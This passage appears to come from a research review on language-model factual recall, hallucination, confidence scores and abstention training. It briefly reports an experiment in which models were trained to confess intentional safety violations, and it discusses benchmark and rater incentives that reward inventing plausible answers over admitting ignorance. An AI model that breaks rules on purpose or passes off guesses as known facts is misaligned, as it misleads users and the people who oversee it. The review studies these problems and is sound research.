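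In one example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also named him with thinking off when the researchers supplied the list without the statement that he was the tenth. When they supplied meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king.

The filter left in facts that mentioned the right answer without linking it to the question, and these could have given the answer away. When the researchers removed every mention of the answer, the benefit shrank but did not disappear.

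How much each mechanism contributes depends on the measure. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to related facts when they count a question as correct if any of many attempts is right. On a single attempt, ordinary thinking scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, excluding a few questions. The meaningless text alone scored nearly as high on both, so extra computation seems to account for most of the single-attempt gain.

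Priming can introduce errors, because the related facts come from the same unreliable memory as the answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each reasoning trace. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce both false facts and wrong answers, which would explain part of this gap. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

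Keeping only the attempts whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. But a developer who can check every intermediate fact by web search could also look up the answer.

### Training models to reach their own facts

Thinking makes every answer slower and more expensive, so it would be better if models could recall more facts directly. One way to train them to do this is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

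Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, did this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to answer without reasoning first and got a reward only for a right answer. The researchers removed every test question that asked about a fact from the training set, so the models could not learn the test answers in training. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 23% to 37% for OLMo 2 7B, and from 21% to 34% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

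Since training never supplied the test facts, the models must have become better at producing answers they could already reach. Yang and colleagues checked this by sampling 128 answers to each question before training. Training corrected about half of the errors on questions where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, but only 6–13% where it had never appeared. With 256 attempts per question, the untrained models got nearly as many questions right at least once as the trained ones did. That count overstates what the untrained models had stored, because 256 attempts will include some lucky guesses.

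Some of the improvement in such experiments comes from how the model words its answers. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to think better about trivia questions. Its score rose by 27 points when the answer had to match the reference exactly, but by only 10 points on a looser measure, so the model had evidently learnt to phrase its answers in the format the test required. Wording is less likely to explain the gains Yang and colleagues found, because their grader accepted different phrasings. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers, which should have taught the format just as well, but it helped much less.

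SimpleQA scores changed little in either study. Yang and colleagues' models stayed at about 4–5%, and Ma and Hewitt's model went from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. When a model almost never produces a right answer, reinforcement learning has few right answers to reinforce. The reward in Yang and colleagues' experiment also scored "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer, so it did not discourage guessing.

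Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, designed a stricter test of whether training improves access or adds facts. They used a large collection of text to identify facts a model had probably never seen. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B only on facts of this kind that it got wrong, and tested it on common facts it had also gotten wrong. The two sets covered different types of relation. Accuracy on the common facts rose from 0% to 10.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised it to just under 1%, so luck on a second attempt can't explain much of the gain.

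Continuing to learn from its own latest answers helped the model most. When the researchers selected its correct answers once and trained on those, it reached 2.4%. When they repeated the selection throughout training, it reached 9.6%. Either way, the model still could not recall about 90% of the test facts, so this is good evidence that training can improve recall, but not that it can fix most recall failures.

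A developer can sometimes get a similar benefit without changing the model's parameters, by writing a better prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked models what medical codes stand for, such as 57.95 (replacing a urinary catheter). Some of the models tended to guess straight away. When the prompt told them to work down through the classification first, from chapter to group to code, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 54% to 72%.

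### Learning a fact without learning to retrieve it

A commercial model might recall rare facts badly because it stored them weakly, and researchers can't be sure how well it learnt them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this problem in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by controlling everything that their models learnt about a set of invented countries and their capitals.

They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages. In the first stage, both copies learnt the capitals of 1,000 countries. One copy saw only statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw the same facts in five forms, including a question with its answer and a label followed by a colon. In the second stage, both copies learnt the capitals of 1,000 new countries from identical statements. The researchers then asked for the new capitals in several ways:

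| Prompt | Copy trained on statements | Copy trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies had learnt the new facts (first row). But when the prompt looked like an item in a list (third row), the first copy scored 0%, and four times as much training on the new facts did not change that. Neither copy had been trained on that exact form, but the second had been trained on similar ones.

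The practice helped even when the facts were false. When Jang and colleagues used the wrong capital for every country in the first stage, the model later got 64% of the new capitals right on the list prompt. When they used currencies instead of capitals, it got 90% right. The model had therefore learnt something about answering that form of prompt, separate from any particular fact. But it improved only a little on a prompt that didn't resemble the ones it had practised (last row of the table).

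The researchers traced the difference to the model's hidden state at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. When they gave the first copy the list prompt but replaced only this state with the one from "The capital of X is", accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap reduced accuracy on the statement prompt from 99.7% to 2.3%.

The new state could have contained the answer, so the researchers also tested states from prompts about other countries. Accuracy was almost as high, at 95.1%, so the swap must have helped the model use a fact already in its weights. Simply ending the list prompt with "is" instead of a colon also produced much of the effect, raising accuracy to 94.8%.

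These results exaggerate how badly a modern assistant would do. The models were small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the facts were invented sentences that all followed the same pattern. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got 60% right on the list prompt without special practice, presumably because it had seen many lists before. An assistant that has read millions of questions, tables and lists will seldom fail because of a colon in the prompt. The experiment still shows that two models can learn the same facts equally well and differ greatly in recalling them.

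### Recall as a separate step

Recall is distinct from both storage and wording. Changing one hidden state brought out the facts while the weights stayed the same, so the facts were already stored. Rephrasing a reply that names the wrong capital doesn't correct it, so the problem isn't the wording either.

A change in parameters does not reliably show that a fix has added facts. Thinking and better prompts improve recall without changing any parameters. Reinforcement learning and practice with different question forms do change them, but the models then recall facts that were not in that training. Both kinds of fix are compatible with the expression-only view, and neither is masking, since both replace wrong answers with right ones.

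Storage and recall are harder to separate while a model is still learning a fact. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues taught a model the new capitals from the same statements, but shifted its hidden state towards the states that other forms of prompt produce. They applied this shift only during training. The model's accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% without the shift. How easily a model recalls a fact therefore depends partly on how it stored the fact, and developers may improve recall by changing how they teach facts. Fine-tuning can also make recall worse. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that training on a specialist subject cut a model's score on open trivia questions from 65% to 44%, while its scores on multiple-choice tests held steady.

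Better recall helps only when the stored information is true, because it also makes a model repeat stored errors more reliably.

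## How well a model can tell knowledge from guesses

A model that can't recall a fact will often guess, and the guess reads just like a recalled fact. To make the model hedge or withhold its guesses, a developer needs a score that is usually lower for guesses than for recalled facts. Any such fix is limited by how well the score separates the two.

### Where the score comes from

The simplest score is the probability that the model gave to its own words. *HACK* used the probability of the answer's first token, and the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's. Generating the answer already produces both measures, but they mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. Even if a model strongly favors Oasis as the answer, it may split its probability between starting with "Oasis" and starting with "The band".

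Measuring agreement between repeated answers avoids this problem. A common version, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all groups. Ten answers that all name Oasis give 0, an eight-to-two split between Oasis and The Stone Roses gives 0.50, and an even split gives 0.69. The model has to generate all ten answers, which takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

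A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that asking after the model had answered usually worked better than asking beforehand. On maths problems, the ratings Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave before answering were no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, while the ratings it gave afterwards were fairly good. The improvement was modest for factual recall.

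With access to the model's activations, a developer can instead train a probe on answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers scored at 80% are right. They discriminate if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. Yona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a developer filtering by confidence could only keep all the answers or none.

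Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination, because rescaling a model's confidence scores can correct their calibration but can't improve how they rank the answers. For example, a model that reports 99% confidence in every right answer and 95% in every wrong one is badly overconfident, but its scores separate right from wrong perfectly, so a developer can treat 95% as a sign of error.

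*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement between answers and an internal signal. Their average calibration errors were all about 4 percentage points, but agreement had more than twice the "resolution" of stated confidence, meaning that accuracy varied much more between its high and low scores. A developer who looked only at calibration would have had no reason to prefer agreement.

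The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a model answers five questions. Its three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and its two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. To withhold both wrong answers, the developer has to withhold every answer that scores 0.6 or less, including the right answer that scores 0.4.

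Like AUROC, the K measure in *Inside-Out* counts pairs of answers, but both answers in a pair are to the same question. AUROC also compares answers to different questions, so it falls when a wrong answer on a familiar subject scores higher than a right answer on an obscure one.

### What imperfect discrimination costs

Yona and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many right answers a developer would lose. They generated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, and drew the scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping curves that resemble measurements on real models. They then adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect. The AUROC was 0.71. When they had the model decline its lowest-scoring answers until only 5% of all questions got a wrong answer, it lost 52% of its right answers. They also give the cost for better scores. Per 100 questions, the results come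 to:

| AUROC | Right answers given | Right answers lost | Wrong answers given | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no declining | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 36 | 39 (52%) | 5 | 59 |
| 0.85 | 54 | 21 (28%) | 5 | 41 |
| 0.95 | Over 71 | Under 4 (under 5%) | 5 | Under 24 |

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model answers 41 of every 100 questions and gets 5 wrong, so 12% of its answers are wrong. If the target were 5% of the answers given, the same simulated scores would leave only about 2 right answers per 100 questions. That figure depends heavily on the shape of the curves at the highest scores, where real models may differ. Two scores with the same AUROC can therefore require giving up very different numbers of right answers to meet the same target, and Yona and colleagues recommend publishing the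 whole trade-off curve.

In the reviewed studies, AUROC on realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68–0.72 when writing biographies. The researchers who reviewed these studies knew of no method that came near 0.95 on questions that demand a lot of knowledge.

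Those models are old, but newer ones don't clearly discriminate better. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 33 frontier models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Confidence separated right from wrong answers best in applied professional subjects and worst in formal reasoning and natural science. On formal reasoning, GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of only 0.54, with an uncertainty range of 0.45 to 0.63. The range is wide partly because strong models make too few mistakes on such an exam for their discrimination to be measured well.

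### Higher scores in 2026

Several results from 2026 exceed 0.85. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports 0.88 for a "confidence head", a small component added to the model and trained to score its answers, compared with 0.80 for three other trained estimators. Probes have scored higher, but some of the highest scores come from flawed tests.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 detection methods on six sets of questions, using 12 open models in all. Four of the sets put both a right and a wrong answer in the prompt, so a detector can learn how wrong answers tend to be worded without learning anything about the model's uncertainty. On one of these sets, HaluEval, comparing the wording of the answers alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. This casts doubt on *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized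 LLMs* (2026), in which probes scored at least 0.997 on HaluEval questions. The same probes scored 0.90–0.93 on TruthfulQA, where wording alone gives 0.69.

The other two sets in *PARALLAX* used answers that models wrote freely. On HaluBench, which covers several subjects, two kinds of probe trained on labelled answers reached about 0.91 with the best model and averaged 0.88 across all 12. Methods that learnt without labels did little better than chance. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stick to the documents supplied with them, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

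The HaluBench result is the best evidence that developers can exceed the older range. If the scores had similar curves, an AUROC of 0.91 would put the loss of right answers between 5% and 28% in the simulation. But the test had only 500 examples, an automated judge supplied the labels, and the questions did not focus on the rare facts that models most often get wrong.

A detector can score above 0.95 if its training supplies the facts. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked two small models for the catalogue numbers of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and counted an answer as wrong if it contained a number that didn't exist. For one model, a classifier that saw only which numbers the model had written scored 0.98. The same numbers could appear in both the training and the test data, so the classifier could learn which ones were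 real.

### Errors made with confidence

Poor discrimination means that some wrong answers score as high as right ones. *HACK* sorts false answers by whether the model had the knowledge to answer correctly and how certain it was:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the knowledge** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Lacks the knowledge** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

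The researchers studied the top left cell most closely. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each trivia question six times, and counted a model as knowing the answer if it was right all six times. They then put harmless instructions before the questions each model knew, and 4–14% of the answers became wrong. For example, Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

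The models were highly certain of 9–43% of these errors, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. That figure alone doesn't show that confident errors are a distinct problem, because any cut-off on an imperfect score will leave some errors above it. The stronger evidence is that confident errors recurred on the same questions. On Natural Questions, with token probability as the measure, the confident errors under two types of prompt overlapped by 26–41%, compared with 5–14% for random samples of errors of the same size.

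Together, the two sets of percentages suggest that confident errors of this kind affect at most a few percent of the questions a model can answer. This estimate excludes errors from false or missing facts, which a model can also make confidently.

Post-training seems to make models more certain of their errors. In the base version of Mistral, which had only pre-training, about 20% of the errors had a certainty of 0.5 or more. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a certainty of 0.9 or more. The larger Gemma 2 model, 27B, was at least as certain of its errors as the 9B version.

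Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, offer one explanation for how a model can hold the right answer and still prefer a wrong one. In 78% of Llama 2's errors, the right answer ranked among the top 320 of about 32,000 tokens in the early or middle layers, but later layers failed to select it. The subject of the question was often more strongly associated with the wrong answer. The top 320 is a loose threshold, and even so, only 33% of errors in GPT-J, an older model, fit this pattern.

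Confident errors affect the choice of fix. In the *HACK* experiments, methods that had the model decline to answer when its certainty was low worked well on errors in general but poorly on confident ones. A simple probe of the model's activations worked about equally well on both, and slightly better when trained on extra examples of confident errors. The activations must therefore have contained some sign of error that the certainty scores did not reflect.

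### When a familiar name passes for a known fact

The "known entity" circuit that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how a model's check on its own knowledge can fail. A longer account on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes the circuit in terms of "features", patterns of activity inside the network that researchers can interpret. Features for unfamiliar names make the model more likely to decline to answer, while features for known entities and known answers make it more likely to answer.

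This check comes from fine-tuning. When the researchers left out the conversation format and gave the model an unfinished sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, it wrote "Pickleball".

They also found an error that the model makes without intervention. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline to name a paper by Karpathy too.

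Familiarity with a name is probably a useful signal on average, because models tend to know more about famous people. But it fails for obscure facts about famous people, where a model can also easily produce a plausible answer.

The circuit is only part of the explanation. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

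### Missing information or weak probes

Researchers disagree about how much better these scores can get. Yona and colleagues conjecture that even a model's internal states often lack the information needed to separate truths from errors. They point to confident errors, and to probes that stop working on new kinds of statement. They also cite OpenAI's "confessions" experiment (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), in which, by their account, models could be trained to confess to intentional safety violations, but this ability did not transfer to hallucinations. They conclude that a model can't learn to report an error it doesn't represent internally.

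That conclusion fits the result, but so does the possibility that a model that gets a date wrong has some internal sign of doubt and has not learnt to report it. To break a rule on purpose, a model has to represent both the rule and the breach. Practice in confessing deliberate acts need not teach it to look for signs of doubt about a fact. The experiment shows that one kind of training was not enough, but it doesn't rule out that the model had some sign of doubt to report.

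Researchers on the other side argue that training pushes models to represent what is true, and that current probes are too crude to read that representation. Results from *Inside-Out* and *HACK* support this view. The probe in *Inside-Out* sometimes ranked the right answer first even though the model never wrote it, and the probe in *HACK* caught confident errors. But the *Inside-Out* result is about comparing answers to the same question, and a probe can rank those correctly without reliably scoring whether the model's chosen answer is right.

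Li and colleagues tested how much activations improve a detector built from what a developer can already see: the prompt, the text of the answer, token probabilities, agreement between samples and stated confidence. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.03 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's gain fell to 0.04 when the detector without activations also had the full text of the response. On the catalogue numbers, the gain was at most about 0.004, but the detector was already nearly perfect there, so activations could add little. Much of what a probe detects in these two models therefore seems to be available from their outputs.

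The two sides may be right about different errors. When a model has the fact but a stray instruction leads it to answer wrongly, its activations may well differ from those behind a right answer. When the model has stored a false fact, a probe may detect nothing unusual unless that fact conflicts with other facts. The HaluBench results make it reasonable to expect better scores from probes trained on labelled answers, but give little reason to expect a score of 0.95 on rare facts.

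### Theoretical lower bounds

Some theorists have tried to prove that errors are unavoidable. The broadest result comes from Xu and colleagues (2024), and Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger version in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They show that there is a possible set of correct answers on which every computable language model makes infinitely many errors. They list all possible models and questions, then define the correct answer to the hundredth question, for example, as one that none of the first hundred models gives. The hundredth model is then wrong on the hundredth question and every later one.

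This proof sets the correct answers so that the models get some questions wrong, and it doesn't establish how often anyone would ask those questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can still make the probability of an error as small as desired. Their result is also far from practice, because they assume nothing about how facts relate to one another. Without such assumptions, a model can't infer an answer it hasn't seen, so "enough" data has to cover nearly every question people are likely to ask.

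Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a more informative bound for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then about a fifth of the birthdays in more text of the same kind would be new. A model that imitates the text faithfully will produce new birthdays about that often. Nothing in its training text indicates which new ones are true, so nearly all will be false.

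OpenAI researchers, including Kalai, extended this result in 2025 to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, they show that:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears only once with an actual answer, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with 1 million.

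The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, but not the miscalibration of a confidence score. It compares how often statements that the model considers likely appear in its own output and in the training text. Ordinary pre-training pushes δ towards zero. The proof also assumes that the training text has no errors and that right answers follow no pattern. A model would probably do worse if the text had errors, and could do better if the answers followed a pattern. In simulations by Miao and Kearns, hallucination rates changed with the novelty of the training data as the theory predicts, according to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026).

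The OpenAI researchers also link a model's errors to how well it can tell valid statements from false ones. They imagine using the model's probabilities to sort an equal mix of valid statements and random false ones. The model's error rate when generating statements is at least twice its error rate when sorting them, minus δ and a term that is small when there are far more possible false statements than valid ones. A calibrated model that missorts 10% of statements would therefore generate errors at least about 20% of the time.

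Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model is very likely to hallucinate if it produces any statements outside its training data. They assume that true statements are a tiny share of all possible ones, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The second assumption rules out inference, but a model that has read that Oasis come from Manchester can safely say they come from England, even if it has never seen that sentence. The result is therefore more convincing for facts like birthdays than for facts that follow from others.

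None of these bounds forces a finished assistant to state falsehoods. The OpenAI researchers say hallucinations are inevitable only for base models and describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

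## Declining to answer

A language model has no fixed list of questions it can answer safely, so each answer has to be judged individually. Researchers use the term abstention for declining to answer because the answer would probably be wrong, as distinct from refusing a harmful request. Developers can train the model to decide when to abstain, or they can have that decision made outside the model.

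Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare the two designs in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. In the first, which they call selective answering, the model answers every question, a separate estimator scores each answer, and the system withholds answers that score below a threshold. The score can be any measure of confidence, from word probabilities to the output of a probe. The model's parameters don't change, and the developer can set a high threshold for medical questions and a low one for pub quizzes without training anything.

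The second design is abstention training. R-Tuning, an early method, tests the model on a set of training questions, then fine-tunes it to follow each answer with "I am sure" if it had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the training text also contained the correct answer to every question the model had missed, so the training taught facts as well as caution. Newer methods use reinforcement learning and set the reward for declining between the rewards for right and wrong answers.

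### When a guess pays

*TruthRL* (2025) gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Declining earns 0, so the model should answer only when p is above 0.5.

During training, the model writes several replies to the same question, and those that score above the group's average become more likely. Suppose four of five replies are wrong and one declines. Under the three-way reward, wrong replies score −1 and declining scores 0, so the average is −0.8 and the model learns to decline more often. A simpler reward that treats declining as a wrong answer gives all five replies the same score, so the model learns nothing from the question. If one reply is right, the simpler reward discourages declining as strongly as it discourages errors. *TruthRL*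 reports that the simpler reward quickly drove abstention to almost zero, while the three-way reward kept a meaningful amount of it.

If declining earns a points instead of 0, answering pays when p is above (1 + a)/2. In theory, then, a developer can choose how cautious the model becomes by choosing a. Zhang and colleagues tried this by training a separate copy of each model for each value. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

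| Reward for declining | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Questions the trained model answered |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 73.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 72.7% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 72.7% |

Although the confidence needed for answering to be worthwhile tripled, answer rates under the three rewards stayed within 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. When the reward for declining was −1, no better than for a wrong answer, the models answered nearly everything. Raising it to −0.9 made them decline far more often, although by the formula they should have declined only when their answer had less than a 5% chance of being right.

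Zhang and colleagues cite Che and colleagues, who blame fading training signals. These signals can fade, for example, when the model starts declining to answer in every reply it writes to a question. All the replies then score the same, so training has nothing to compare.

### Benchmarks and the incentive to guess

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The OpenAI researchers who derived the lower bound on errors argue that hallucinations survive post-training because developers tune models to score well on these tests, which rewards guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) expresses this incentive as an expected score, which is zero for declining and positive for a guess with any chance of being right. It adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so post-training on their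 preferences can reward inventing a plausible answer over admitting ignorance.

On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model but gives far more wrong answers. If each correct answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

Whether guessing raises the expected score also depends on the size of the penalty. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing helps when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points and 90% for 9 points. A test that deducted a quarter of a point would still reward any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right.

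The OpenAI researchers propose changing the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards. They think adding more hallucination tests won't be enough.

Some test designers have taken up the idea. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks for three facts about a person or thing and gives one point for each right fact, or one point for declining. This is a mild incentive to decline, since a reply with one right fact and two false ones scores the same. A model with a 40% chance of getting each fact right should expect 1.2 points if it answers, provided its reply is recognisably about the right subject. The headline model ranking described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines nine tests, one of which, AA-Omniscience, goes further and subtracts points for wrong answers. That gives developers a reason to care about guessing, though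 the company added a test rather than rescoring the old ones.

The argument about incentives explains why models guess when they could decline. But better scoring doesn't give a model a way to identify which of its answers are guesses. The experiments with different rewards also suggest that models respond to a new incentive rather crudely.

### Coverage and risk

It is hard to compare two models that decline at different rates. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Of all questions, the first answers about 5% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to decline, because the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers.

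They therefore measure *coverage*, the share of questions that the model answers, and *risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong. Comparing two methods fairly means comparing their risks at the same coverage.

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 wrong, and that a developer then withholds 300 of the answers:

| | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Risk |
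|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 600 | 400 | 40% | 40% |
| Withholds 300 at random | 420 | 280 | 28% | 40% |
| Withholds 300, of which 240 were wrong | 540 | 160 | 16% | 22.9% |
| Same, plus 35 net corrections | 575 | 125 | 12.5% | 17.9% |

Withholding answers at random removes 120 wrong answers and 180 right ones, which leaves the risk at 40%. In the third row, the developer has chosen well which answers to withhold, and the risk falls.

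The last row adds a different kind of improvement, in the answers themselves. Training may turn some wrong answers right and some right ones wrong, and here it corrects 35 more than it spoils.

At a given coverage, risk can fall only in these two ways. The number of wrong answers that remain is the original number, minus the net corrections, minus the wrong answers withheld. Dividing by the number of questions answered gives the risk:

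risk = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

In this formula, r₀ is the risk before any withholding and c is the coverage. A, which Zhang and colleagues call answering ability, is the number of net corrections divided by the number of questions answered. D, or distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld answers that were originally wrong. For the last row, the formula gives 0.4/0.7 − 0.05 − (0.3/0.7) × 0.8, or 0.179. When two methods start from the same model and have the same coverage, only A and D can differ.

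### Where trained abstention gets its advantage

Zhang and colleagues used the formula to compare TruthRL with thresholds. They tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1) on three sets of questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects). For each of the nine combinations, they trained a model with TruthRL and measured its coverage, then set a threshold on the untrained model that gave the same coverage.

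TruthRL had a lower risk, averaging 26.9%, than a threshold on semantic entropy (the measure of agreement between repeated answers), which averaged 31.3%. Of the answers that TruthRL withheld, 84.3% had been wrong before training, compared with 84.6% for the threshold, so TruthRL's lower risk did not come from better choices about which questions to decline. The share was smaller for weaker scores, at 74.8% when the model judged whether its own answer was true and 59.5% for word probabilities. A comparison with word probabilities alone would therefore have suggested that training taught the model to abstain better.

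The remaining improvement came from better answers, which a threshold can't produce because it only withholds answers. TruthRL's net corrections came to 5.1% of the questions it answered and were positive in all nine combinations.

The results for Qwen 2.5 on TriviaQA are close to the example of 1,000 questions. About 40% of the model's original answers were wrong, and TruthRL and the threshold each withheld 27% of all answers. The withheld answers had been wrong 86% of the time for TruthRL and 87% for the threshold. TruthRL still had a lower risk, 16.2% against 22.1%, entirely because it also corrected some wrong answers.

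TruthRL rewards correct answers without supplying them, so the corrections probably reflect better recall, like the gains from reinforcement learning in models that had to answer every question. Abstention accounts for only part of the improvement.

### Training for accuracy first

If the advantage comes from the answers, a developer could train for accuracy alone and use a threshold for abstention afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". During training, the model gets +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". After training, an estimator scores each answer, and a threshold on that score determines which answers the user sees.

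They compared TAPS with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a variant of reinforcement learning that adjusts the value of declining as training proceeds. In each row below, all the methods have the same coverage. The figures are average risks over the nine combinations, with a probe as the estimator:

| Compared with | Abstention training | Threshold on the original model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
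| TruthRL (0 for declining) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than applying a threshold to a model with no extra training. Training for accuracy reduced the risk further in 81 of 90 comparisons with the same estimator, by 3.6 points on average.

The result against TruthRL is closer. Across TruthRL's three rewards, TAPS had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average. That lead came entirely from Qwen 3, the only model built to reason before answering, on which TAPS was about 5 points better. TAPS was slightly worse on the other two models. The experiment shows that a model doesn't need to learn abstention to match one that did, but it's weak evidence that keeping abstention separate from what the model learns lowers risk. The stronger reason to prefer TAPS is that the developer can still change the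 abstention threshold.

Training for accuracy raised it by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every case, but in Llama it often made word probabilities, self-judgement and semantic entropy much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A threshold based on those estimates then becomes less reliable. A probe held up better because the researchers fitted a new one to each trained model. A developer who keeps the old estimator after training a model could lose part of the benefit. Once fitted, a probe also takes much less computation to run than semantic entropy.

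A developer who adds a threshold to a model that has already learnt to abstain can withhold more answers, but can't recover the ones the model never wrote. With Qwen 3, this combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage and lost to it at higher coverage.

All three models are small, and another model marked their answers. That model agreed with human markers on 91% of 300 checked outputs, and nearly all its mistakes were right answers marked wrong, so the true risks are probably a little lower than reported.

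### Binary RAR and CASAL

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduces Binary RAR ("retrieval-augmented reward"), which is meant to also work for long answers that may contain dozens of claims. The method looks up web pages about the question and has another model compare them with the reply. The reply gets a reward of 1 if that model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

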